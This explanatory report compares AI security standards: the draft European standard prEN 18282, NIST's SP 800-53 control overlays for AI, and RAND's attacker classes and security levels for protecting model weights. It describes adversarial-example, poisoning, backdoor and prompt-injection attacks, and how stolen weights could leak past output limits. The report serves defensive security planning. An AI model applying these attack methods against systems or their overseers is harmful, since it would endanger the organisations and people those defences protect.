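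An image classifier shows why this matters. Let L(x) be the classifier's error on a picture x. A white-box tester has the weights and can therefore calculate, in one pass forward and one pass back through the model, how L would change if each number in the picture rose slightly. These rates of change form the gradient, ∇L(x). The tester then shifts every number by a small amount ε in whichever direction increases the error:

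x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

A person may see no difference between the two pictures, but the classifier gets the new one wrong. ETSI lists gradient-based techniques like this among the tests that require full knowledge.

A black-box tester has to estimate the gradient from the classifier's scores. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Raising and lowering each one to see how the score changes takes 301,056 queries for a single step. Better methods need far fewer, but a limit on queries is still an obstacle. A grey-box tester can often avoid it by calculating the gradient on the public model and trying the altered picture on the company's version, since attacks often carry over between similar models.

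Whether a system passes can depend on how much access the attacker is assumed to have. In a hypothetical case, the acceptance criterion is that attacks succeed on at most 2% of pictures. A black-box tester with 1,000 queries succeeds on 1%, so the system passes. If the tester has white-box access to the same model, attacks succeed on 40% and the system fails.

An assessor can check the testers' knowledge of a model by asking which files they had. But knowledge is a poor guide to an attacker's strength, since even a student who downloads an open model has full knowledge of it. The Common Criteria also score time, expertise and equipment, but the headings of prEN 18282 mention only knowledge.

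### A minimum, or the provider's choice

National standards bodies sell the complete draft. The German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), costs from €149.80. The free sections (the contents list, introduction and scope) don't specify a minimum strength of attacker or a scale of security levels. The provider seems to choose the level of protection, within a process that others can inspect. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. According to the introduction, the measures do not guarantee protection against every attack.

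The companion draft on risk management, prEN 18228, takes a similar approach. Providers must set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* "does not specify acceptable risk levels". prEN 18282 describes AI-specific threats and weaknesses for use in that wider risk management process instead of creating a second one. prEN 18228 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and expressly excludes risks to organisations, whereas a note in prEN 18282 describes cybersecurity risk as harm to an organisation, although the draft's introduction also mentions harm to people. A provider should follow the broader reading, which includes both, because a leak of job applications may seriously harm the applicants while doing little harm to the company.

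The case for letting providers choose which attacker to assume is much the same as for ISO/IEC 42001, since high-risk systems range from exam marking to border control. But a provider that assumes a weak attacker will find the tests easier to pass, and under self-assessment the provider itself decides whether that assumption is reasonable.

The committee could reduce this problem by making white-box tests the default and requiring providers to justify any weaker test in writing. Most providers that train their own models already have the weights, so the extra cost would be modest. Providers that build on another company's closed model would need an exception or that company's help.

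Documentation gives some protection against a convenient choice. Regulators can demand the technical file, and Article 13 of the Act requires providers to state in their instructions for customers the level of cybersecurity against which they tested the system. A statement such as "tested against black-box attackers with 1,000 queries" gives customers considerably more information than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would.

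### The enquiry and the accelerated procedure

A European standard normally goes through an enquiry, in which national bodies vote and comment on a draft. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that organisations with partner or liaison status can also comment. The committee then revises the text, and the national bodies take a formal vote on the final version.

In October 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC allowed the main AI Act standards to be published without a formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). It also asked the committee to have small groups of already active experts finish the drafts. Two weeks earlier, the board had postponed new AI projects that had no direct link to the Commission's request.

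If the committee skips the formal vote, it defers comments from the enquiry to the next version, on which work begins straight after publication, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). CEN and CENELEC call skipping the vote an exceptional and temporary measure. The committee's later calendar, described in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), still had strictly time-limited phases for resolving comments, so some changes may reach the first edition. Even so, a country that wanted prEN 18282 to specify a minimum attacker had to either vote yes and perhaps wait years for the change, or vote no and delay a standard that companies needed.

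The enquiry on prEN 18282 lasted about two months, compared with 12 weeks for prEN 18286, the quality management standard. It ran from 7 May to 6 July according to the Serbian project page, ISS's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), while Germany took comments from 15 May to 15 July. These national pages don't give the result of the vote. The British comment page, BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, shows no public comments. This is weak evidence of agreement, because BSI also accepts comments by email and experts often work through national committees.

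The standard was still under development in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. A catalogue entry for the CEN-CENELEC draft lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date. Publication alone would not create a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews whether a standard accurately reflects the Act, and only then cites it in the Official Journal.

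EN 18286 has already been through this process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and its harmonised status took effect about three months later, on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). If prEN 18282 appears on schedule and takes equally long to gain that status, companies could rely on it from about mid-April 2027.

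That would be in time only because the EU has postponed the duties. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

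The speed of the process has also drawn attention to how open it is. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho's call for more transparency from the bodies that write these standards. Openness matters because assumptions about attackers are partly political. A company that sells AI systems would often want a standard to assume a weaker attacker than the people judged by those systems would want it to assume.

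### Whether the hospital's system is high-risk

The hospital that fine-tunes a free model would be a provider under the Act, because it develops the system and puts it into service under its own name. It would also be a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system. Whether Article 15(5) applies depends on what the system is for.

The Act lists the triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use, but not the summarising of notes for a doctor. AI is also high-risk if medical device law requires an outside assessment of it. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device and usually needs such an assessment, while software that only stores or retrieves records is generally not a medical device. Summarising software falls between these categories, because a summary that leaves out an allergy could change a patient's treatment. Hospitals that make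 devices only for their own use can be exempt from outside assessment under certain conditions. The Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft when the law firm Arthur Cox described them in *EU AI Act* (2026).

A tool that only shortens notes for doctors to check is probably not high-risk. It would probably be high-risk if the hospital used it to rank emergency patients or sold it to other hospitals to suggest diagnoses. The ranking tool would have to comply by December 2027 and the diagnostic one by August 2028.

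The hospital could still use prEN 18282 voluntarily, and some of it would fit well. One definition covers malicious code that is hidden in a model file and runs when someone loads it, which is a real danger with free downloads. The question of how much an attacker knows is also useful, because the base model is public. The hospital should therefore ask for at least a grey-box test, even though its fine-tuned copy is private. But it would need a different standard for conventional attacks, such as a criminal group using a stolen password to enter the main records system.

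## NIST's control overlays: tailoring by how the AI is used

The committee behind prEN 18282 starts from attacks that are specific to AI and leaves ordinary break-ins to other standards. NIST instead starts from SP 800-53, its catalogue of controls for any kind of computer system, and is adapting it to AI one use at a time. A chatbot that summarises documents and an agent that can send emails would therefore get different overlays. NIST planned four volumes of these overlays in January 2026, but so far it has published only an outline of one.

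### The catalogue and its blanks

SP 800-53 contains more than a thousand controls and enhancements (stricter or more specific additions to a control). They fall into 20 families, such as access control, incident response and supply chain risk management. Each control and enhancement has a code. AC-06 is the sixth control in the access control family, and SC-07(10) is the tenth enhancement of the seventh control in the system and communications protection family.

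Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. RA-05, for example, requires an organisation to scan its systems for vulnerabilities but leaves the frequency blank. A parks service can then scan every quarter and a tax authority every night under the same control.

A federal agency starts from the low, moderate or high baseline, depending on how much harm a breach would do. National security systems follow separate guidance, according to NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*. The harm rating is a rough substitute for an attacker profile, because spies and criminals usually put more effort into systems that matter more. The substitute fails when breaches of two systems would do similar harm but the systems attract very different attackers.

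An agency can then tailor the baseline itself or use a published overlay.

### SP 800-172: a supplement against advanced persistent threats

NIST has written security requirements to counter a particular class of attacker before. SP 800-172 supplements the security rules for contractors that hold controlled unclassified information, which is government information that is sensitive but not classified. The supplement is meant to protect information associated with a critical programme or "high value asset" from advanced persistent threats. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026) is the current edition, Revision 3, which NIST released on 13 May 2026 to replace the February 2021 edition.

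The requirements in SP 800-172 bind a contractor only if a federal agency selects them and writes them into a contract. NIST doesn't expect agencies to select all of them, and tells each agency to choose based on its mission and risk assessments. *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, nevertheless advises some contractors to plan for the revision before the US Department of War adopts it.

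NIST says the requirements in its supplement against skilled attackers are consistent with their source controls in SP 800-53, so the supplement draws on the generic catalogue. The 2021 edition, for example, requires dual authorisation, meaning two people must approve a sensitive operation. The requirement does not refer to attackers and would be reasonable in a bank. The supplement is attacker-specific mainly because NIST picked controls that would hinder a patient, well-funded intruder.

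The weights of a commercial model are not normally government information, so SP 800-172 would rarely bind an AI developer, though a developer could still borrow from it. NIST has not named it among the documents it will use for the AI overlays, although Victoria Pillitteri, one of the two authors of SP 800-172, also works on the overlays.

### Five uses of AI

NIST launched its AI project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), in August 2025. In the webinar *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) said the controls for AI would "largely be similar to those required for any type of software". Many organisations have already implemented SP 800-53 and know how to assess its controls, so an overlay would take them less work to adopt than a new standard.

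NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the purpose of each of five use cases, which NIST plans to cover in four volumes:

| Use case | Example | Planned volume |
|---|---|---|
| Generative assistant | Staff use a language model to summarise or analyse documents, including text it retrieves from internal files or the web | 8605B |
| Predictive AI | A system forecasts machine failures, screens CVs or assesses loan applications | 8605A |
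| Single agent | An agent creates calendar entries for an employee | 8605D |
| Multiple agents | Several agents coordinate their actions to complete a task | 8605D |
| AI developers | A company protects the data, weights and settings of the models it builds | 8605C |

The calendar example comes from ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes Guide for AI Security Control Overlays*. A separate introductory volume, 8605, will explain the method.

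Pillitteri and Vassilev describe that method in four steps. The organisation identifies its use case, assesses the risks, selects and tailors controls, and compares them with the controls it already has. Their example is the risk that someone corrupts a model so that it behaves wrongly or contains a backdoor. They match this risk to 11 existing controls and enhancements, including least privilege, integrity checks, malware protection and supply chain controls, and indicate that the list is incomplete. The organisation then looks for gaps. For instance, it may already run integrity checks on its software but not on its model files.

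Sorting the overlays by use makes sense because how a system is used determines much of the damage an attack can do, and an organisation knows how it uses a system far better than it knows who might attack it.

However, two organisations that use AI in the same way can face very different attackers. A supermarket chain and a defence contractor might both screen CVs with the same software. Most people who try to cheat the supermarket's system want a job, whereas a foreign intelligence service might want to place an engineer at the contractor. Both organisations would use the same predictive overlay. Starting from the high baseline would not solve the contractor's problem, because that baseline does not address advanced persistent threats either.

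### Two controls from the predictive AI outline

NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of the predictive overlay on 8 January, for discussion at a workshop the following week. In one of the outline's two example uses, a model reads sensor data, predicts when equipment will fail and orders maintenance. In the other, a model screens CVs, and the organisation updates it after interviews and hires. NIST assumes that the organisation rates its system as moderate impact and has implemented the moderate baseline, but has said it will revisit this assumption.

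AC-06, on least privilege, shows how a generic control changes. In its generic form, it requires an organisation to give users, and programs acting for them, only the access they need for their tasks. A recruitment company could apply this to ordinary IT by letting only two administrators change its applicant database.

In the outline, NIST extends the idea to "services, models, and pipelines", where a pipeline is the chain of programs that prepares data and trains a model. It suggests that organisations consider giving the training pipeline, the live service and any monitoring agent separate identities, and limiting each one to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. At the recruitment company, the training pipeline could read past hiring records and write a new model. The live service could read that model but not alter it. An attacker who took over the live service through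 a malicious CV file could not then plant a backdoor in the model.

The generic text of RA-05, on vulnerability scanning, requires scans at a frequency the organisation chooses, and again when someone reports a new vulnerability that might affect the system. The recruitment company might have chosen to scan once a month. In its overlay, NIST specifies the frequency further, recommending scans when the system goes live, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals the organisation sets from its risk assessment.

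This is an improvement for a system that changes often. If the company retrained its model and updated its machine learning libraries two days after the monthly scan, a flaw in a new library could otherwise go unnoticed for four weeks. NIST now leaves less to the organisation, which still has to decide which changes are "significant" and set the regular interval. Ordinary scanners look for known software flaws, so they could find a library that lets someone tamper with the model, but not a backdoor already in its weights.

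In the outline, NIST added AI-specific discussion to all 11 of the controls and enhancements it worked through. It filled in a blank in one of them but did not change the binding text of any. Assessors check the binding text, while the discussion only explains it. A company that already satisfied AC-06 for its ordinary IT could therefore argue that it still does, even if it hasn't given its training pipeline a separate identity.

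The overlay would still add requirements, because six of the 11 are not in the moderate baseline. One of the six is SC-07(10), which requires measures and tests to stop information from leaving the system. NIST listed 48 further candidates, including penetration testing, output filtering and provenance (records of where a component came from). It described the content as illustrative, so the final overlay may have firmer wording.

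### Delays and a new name

NIST initially aimed to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, it moved the target for the introductory volume and the predictive overlay to the third fiscal quarter, April to June 2026. NIST planned to finalise the whole series in 2027 if it had the resources.

As of 2 December 2026, the project page listed no draft overlay, and its latest technical document was the January outline. The main development since then has been a change of name. The page, now titled NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, records that COSAiS became COSIS on 20 October. The change follows the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September. Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

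Many people use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, so the new name could mislead them. The five use cases have not changed and still include software that screens CVs. NIST left its earlier documents unchanged, so readers will find both names. The overlays will be optional under either name.

### How NIST describes attackers

NIST builds the overlays partly from AI 100-2, the classification of attacks by Apostol Vassilev and colleagues. Vassilev also presented the overlays project. AI 100-2 describes attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to make a predictive AI system unavailable, make it give wrong answers or extract private information from it. Attackers of generative AI may also want to misuse the model, for instance by getting it to produce material its owner forbids.

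"Capabilities" here means only the parts of the system the attacker can reach or control, such as the training data, the labels on that data, the model, the source code or the inputs, and not skill or money. The CV screening system might face these attackers:

| Attacker | Goal | Capability | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant who hides text in a CV | Get a better ranking | Controls one input | Black-box |
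| Recruiter who records false interview results | Bias future rankings | Controls some labels | Black-box or grey-box |
| Engineer who alters the model | Favour a friend | Controls the model and source code | White-box |

An intelligence service could appear in any row of the table, because it could submit a CV, enlist the recruiter or bribe the engineer. The table would still help the company choose controls. Filtering hidden text guards against the applicant but not the recruiter, so the company could also have a second person confirm interview results.

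NIST uses only part of this scheme in the predictive outline. Each control ends with codes for the relevant attacks, such as data poisoning and model poisoning for AC-06. The codes partly reflect attackers' goals, because AI 100-2 groups attacks by goal, but NIST does not label controls by the attacker's assumed capabilities or knowledge. It explicitly addresses knowledge only under SC-07(10), where it quotes AI 100-2 as saying that attackers who already know more can extract more. Even there, NIST suggests basing how often to test on the sensitivity of the data and the importance of the system, and does not mention the attacker's strength.

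The enhancement SA-11(02) requires developers to model threats and includes a blank for information about "known or assumed threats". NIST could have suggested an entry that describes an attacker, such as "an employee with access to the training data" or "a criminal group with six months to spend". It added only general discussion advising developers to keep their understanding of threats up to date. RA-03(02), one of the 48 further candidates, calls for organisations to use intelligence from all available sources in their risk assessments. This would push them to study their attackers, but they would still decide which ones to plan for.

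AI 100-2 also limits the attacks that the overlays are likely to cover. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that AI 100-2's terminology is not meant to be exhaustive. Cisco is promoting a rival framework, but it is right about this. The classification also leaves out break-ins, such as copying a weights file from a server. NIST partly covers that theft by assuming the organisation already has ordinary security controls. Under SC-07(10), NIST suggests that ordinary IT methods may prevent leaks during training, and it concentrates on the deployed system. That focus makes more sense for a company with a CV model than for a frontier developer, whose weights are valuable as soon as training ends.

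### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, is a much more general layer above the overlays. Congress told NIST to write it in a 2020 law, and NIST spent 18 months drafting it. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes it as open to organisations of all sizes and neutral as to sector and use. It has four functions, which the recruitment company could apply to security like this:

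- Govern: make a named manager responsible for the security of the ranking system.
- Map: record that anyone on the internet can send the system a CV.
- Measure: test how often hidden text changes a ranking.
- Manage: decide which weaknesses to fix first.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) counts the framework's focus on outcomes as a strength, because organisations can fit their controls and evidence to their own sector and risks. The same focus means that the company could carry out all four functions with a weak test. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, is more specific about security but also organises its guidance by outcomes. The overlays are meant to supply the implementation details that the framework and the profile leave out.

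### A study that scored the gaps

In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well the AI Risk Management Framework works as a security guide. They also audited the UK data protection regulator's AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. Five researchers read the documents line by line and flagged any recommendation that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. They rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, then used both ratings to class it as low, medium, high or extremely high risk. Four industry experts then reviewed some of the concerns, mostly the more serious ones, and the team kept those that at least three experts accepted.

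The team found 136 concerns and reported that the NIST framework left 69.23% of the identified risks "unaddressed". That figure sounds alarming, but the formula divides the number of concerns rated high or extremely high by the total number of concerns. "Unaddressed" therefore means only that the researchers rated a concern as serious. The published percentages also do not match the study's own counts:

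| Document | Concerns | High or extremely high | Published gap | Gap calculated from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 78 | 49 | 69.23% | 62.8% |
| UK toolkit | 30 | 19 | 80.00% | 63.3% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 75.00% | 60.7% |

After this correction, the three documents score almost the same. The study has other inconsistencies. One table swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI, and the discussion gives the NIST gap as 56.41%.

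Another metric depends only on how many root causes a document has. Madhavan and colleagues calculate each root cause's share of the total risk and then average the shares. The shares add up to 1, so the average is always 1/4 for a document with four root causes and 1/3 for a document with three. They report 0.25 for the NIST framework and the UK toolkit, which have four root causes each, and 0.33 for ALTAI, which has three, and they treat ALTAI's higher score as a sign of weakness.

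Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including the small number of experts, the subjective ratings and the decision to audit each document in isolation. Auditing in isolation matters particularly for NIST, because a federal agency would use the framework alongside SP 800-53. They also accept that the three documents were never primarily security standards, and they aim their criticism at organisations that rely on them as if they were.

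The study's examples are more useful than its scores. In the NIST material, the researchers found the undefined term "acceptable limits" and "regular tracking" with no stated frequency. The five researchers agreed closely on what to flag, which is fair evidence that the wording is vague, but not that the vagueness has caused breaches. SP 800-53 leaves similar details open, but it requires the organisation to specify them, so an assessor can check whether the organisation keeps to what it specified.

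### Choosing an overlay

The hospital that fine-tunes a free model to summarise patient notes would need volume 8605B, "Adapting and Using Generative AI". NIST's generative use case includes summaries for internal staff and models that an organisation runs on its own machines. Pillitteri and Vassilev's list of risks for this use case includes data extraction and indirect prompt injection, two of the hospital's main worries. If the hospital also used AI to rank emergency patients, it could add the predictive overlay, because NIST intends organisations to combine overlays. It should first check whether the assumption of moderate impact fits, since a summary that left out an allergy could kill a patient.

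Until NIST publishes 8605B, the hospital could borrow from the predictive outline. Under CM-04, on analysing the impact of changes, NIST warns that minor changes to a system's configuration can significantly alter a model's behaviour, so the hospital could retest the summaries after every software update. The outline is less helpful on prompt injection. NIST suggests checking inputs for system commands, much as programmers check for commands aimed at a database, but an instruction hidden in a patient's letter may be ordinary English, with no system command to detect.

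The frontier developer would need volume 8605C, which is for AI developers. In that volume, NIST plans to link SP 800-53 to two of its other documents. SP 800-218A identifies the parts of a model that matter most for security and good practices for protecting them, and the draft AI 800-1 covers the misuse of powerful models. If NIST keeps its assumption of moderate impact, the developer should start from the high baseline and add requirements from SP 800-172. The developer would still have to look outside NIST's project for an overlay written to defend against state attackers, such as the SL5 draft standard.

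## RAND's security levels: matching protection of model weights to five classes of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes five classes of attacker, estimates what each could do, and proposes five matching levels of protection. This helps a frontier developer judge how much security would keep out a foreign intelligence service, which an ISO/IEC certificate or a NIST baseline does little to show. The paper covers only the theft of frontier models' weights, so it excludes data poisoning, as well as prompt injection that doesn't make a computer run the attacker's code.

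In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Sella Nevo, the lead author, explains why someone would steal weights. A thief avoids the cost of training, which estimates at the time put at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running the stolen model would usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (about 750 words).

### Five classes of attacker

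RAND calls the classes "operational capacity" categories, numbered OC1 to OC5. Each is a short attacker profile.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access |
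| OC4 | 100 people, including spies and specialists in physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The classes describe operations rather than the organisations that run them. According to RAND, the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a few top priorities. A developer therefore has to estimate both what a state can do and how much it wants the developer's weights.

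Insiders are hard to place in these classes because a disgruntled researcher may have no budget or hacking skills but already has access to the weights. RAND put insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal syndicate, although the controls only partly overlap.

Real attackers will also fall between classes. The invented team in the first section had ten skilled people, a year and a stolen password. It is about the size of an OC3 team, but RAND assumes that outside attackers in OC3 have only months and no existing access. RAND treats the classes as thresholds on a continuum, so a developer would pick the nearest class and adjust its defences.

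### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND's researchers listed 38 types of attack in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines
- using stolen or guessed credentials
- breaking the access control system
- getting round that system, for instance through a less secure copy of the weights
- attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its outputs
- reaching isolated networks or intercepting signals
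- getting physical access to machines
- compromising suppliers
- recruiting, pressuring or planting people

The list includes an attack only if it had a documented real case, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

Experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack, on a scale from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). These are three of the 38 rows, with the scores converted into percentages:

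| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known flaws in software that nobody has updated | 40–60% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired by the company | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

The percentages apply to one operation against an average technology company that uses only widely available security measures. "Success" means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily obtaining them. The estimates also account for whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk.

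RAND's researchers used the scores to help decide the level for each control. They generally put a control at the lowest level where the matching attackers score above 1 for the attack it defends against. Controls against planted employees therefore become necessary at RAND level 4, because OC4 is the first class to score above 1 for that attack.

The rule lets a level omit defences against attacks with up to a 20% chance of success, which is not always negligible. If ten groups each made an independent attempt with a 15% chance, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. RAND warns that repeated attempts raise the risk. Its researchers also adjusted the levels after consulting experts, so they did not rely on the rule alone.

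The scores are most useful for finding attacks that a company used to defending against criminals might overlook. RAND counts eight attacks that score 1 for the three lower classes but higher for OC4 or OC5, although its published table contains nine. These attacks include planted employees, armed break-ins and gaining leverage over the company through an investor.

### What each level adds

RAND labels its security levels SL1 to SL5. Each includes all the controls of the levels below it.

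| RAND level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1 | Encrypted weights, a second login factor, software updates normally within two weeks |
| 2 | OC2 | Weights kept only on servers, penetration tests by outsiders, qualified staff on call at all hours |
| 3 | OC3 | Tools for using the weights without copying them, an insider threat programme, elite testers who receive employee credentials, two independent layers of security |
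| 4 | OC4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, about 100 security staff, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| 5 | OC5 | A completely isolated network or purpose-built devices, armed guards, protection equal to that for top secret information, eight independent layers |

An independent layer is one that should hold even if every other layer fails. The number of independent layers rises because states can stockpile flaws that nobody else knows about, and any one of those flaws might defeat a layer.

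Many of the controls at the lower levels are generic. RAND describes level 2 as mainly applying industry best practice everywhere. For level 3, it also calls for the measures in NIST SP 800-171 (the rules for contractors that hold controlled unclassified information) or their equivalent. RAND's main contribution is to say which class of attacker each set of controls should stop.

The controls become more disruptive from level 4. RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, so a developer may have to change how it builds data centres. The security team also needs the power to block product changes that would put the weights at risk, even commercially important ones.

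RAND is less confident about level 5, the highest level. It defines levels 1 to 4 by what a system "can likely thwart", but level 5 by what it "could plausibly be claimed to thwart". In 2024, RAND said that reaching level 5 was "currently not possible", partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist.

### Access to the weights, from level 1 to level 5

Both organisations in the first section's example restrict access to the model file. RAND makes that generic control progressively more demanding:

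- At level 1, only relevant groups of employees have access, and a log records which account used the weights and when.
- At level 2, employees also need a hardware security key and a connection to the internal network. The whole development team may still have access, and researchers may make copies on other servers that meet the same rules.
- At level 3, even authorised employees normally work through software that makes copying difficult. No more than 20 people can make copies, and each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.
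- At level 4, hardware limits how much data can leave the protected machines. No one person, or pair of people, can physically reach them without further approval.
- At level 5, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, or inside tamper-resistant devices that can run the model but cannot output its weights. Nobody works with the system alone.

The change at level 3 is especially important because it deals with employees who need the weights every day. RAND suggests several ways for them to work. The security team can approve a few functions that are hard to abuse, such as sending text to the model and receiving its answer. Researchers who need more freedom can run any code on the weights, but the server releases only a small amount of data. For the most flexible work, researchers can use the weights freely in an isolated room where no storage devices may be carried in or out.

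Limits on outgoing data work because the weight files are so large. If the weights take up one terabyte (1,000 GB) and the server may release 1% of that amount each year, as in RAND's example for level 3, a thief would need 100 years to extract the whole file.

However, a thief may not need the whole file. A model whose weights take 16 bits each can often work fairly well at 4 bits, which reduces what the thief needs to 250 GB. If a quarter of the model is enough for dangerous capabilities, that falls to 62.5 GB, or just over six years of output. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the file size.

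The example limit at level 4 is 5% a year, but it covers every network connection, not just the ones researchers use. At that rate, 62.5 GB could leave in only 15 months, so a developer should probably choose a lower limit. RAND acknowledges that setting the threshold needs more research. At level 5, up to 50 GB a month (600 GB a year) may leave the isolated network in any form. That cap does little by itself to protect a one-terabyte model, and the developer relies mainly on several people reviewing everything that leaves.

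### How the experts made their estimates

RAND interviewed 32 experts, according to the report's methods chapter (the conclusion says 31). Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, six were government security specialists, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts and two specialised in insider threats. RAND therefore heard from people who knew how the companies worked, but almost half the experts worked for companies that would have to pay for the controls.

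Most experts addressed only a minority of the attacks, and some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. RAND calls the resulting scores a "center of mass" of opinion, not an average. It discarded claims that known cases contradicted, such as that a class of attacker was incapable of an attack it had already carried out.

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 and differed over details at level 3, but they disagreed much more about levels 4 and 5. Some thought the level 3 controls would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others thought unnecessary or impractical.

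This makes the lower half of the scale much more reliable than the upper half. A developer that meets the level 2 benchmark can be fairly confident that most security experts would consider it protected against opportunistic criminals. Level 4 requires far more, but experts would disagree about whether an intelligence service could still break in to a developer that meets it.

### Protecting ideas instead of files

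*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended RAND's method from model weights to the secret techniques that developers use to build and improve models. Examples include a better model design, a new way to clean training data and a cheaper method of running a finished model.

Algorithmic ideas can be extremely valuable. "Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance about every eight months. Someone who steals a model's weights can use that model immediately. Benefiting from a stolen technique takes computers, data and engineers, but the thief could then apply it to every later model.

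The researchers kept the five classes of attacker and the nine categories of attack. They identified 44 types of attack, of which 38 came from the work on model weights. The six new ones include questioning staff in casual conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and learning secrets from former employees.

Knowledge in people's heads is harder to protect than a file. A limit on outgoing data can stop someone from copying a terabyte, but a short conversation may be enough to pass on an important idea. Researchers can use weights without being able to read them, but they usually have to understand a technique to work with it. Researchers who resign also still know the techniques after the company cancels their logins.

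The main defence is therefore to limit how many people know the complete idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, which become stricter as follows:

- Insight level 1 mostly carries over ordinary security measures from the work on weights.
- Insight level 2 adds an informal rule that teams share sensitive research only with those who need it.
- Insight level 3 turns this into formal compartments, with lists of who may enter each one.
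- Insight level 4 uses encryption to separate the compartments and restricts travel, remote work and publications.
- Insight level 5 bars staff from belonging to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, bans remote work on the protected ideas and includes living quarters on site.

The top levels would hinder AI research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects. The study drew on 20 experts, only one of whom had expertise in AI research, so it may describe the threats better than the burden on researchers. Experts with a cybersecurity background tended to question expensive physical protections that those from intelligence agencies considered essential.

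Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework "conditional rather than prescriptive". They set out what a company would probably need to protect a given idea from a given class of attacker, but let the company decide which ideas deserve protection. A company could choose RAND level 4 for its weights and insight level 2 for its techniques. The 2024 levels are similarly conditional, since RAND does not say which level a company must reach.

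### Developers' own commitments

Before RAND published its levels, developers had begun writing safety frameworks that link a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs. RAND cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2023 frameworks, and notes that such frameworks often specified which attackers a model should be secure against without giving concrete plans for the security measures. RAND intended its levels to help fill that gap.

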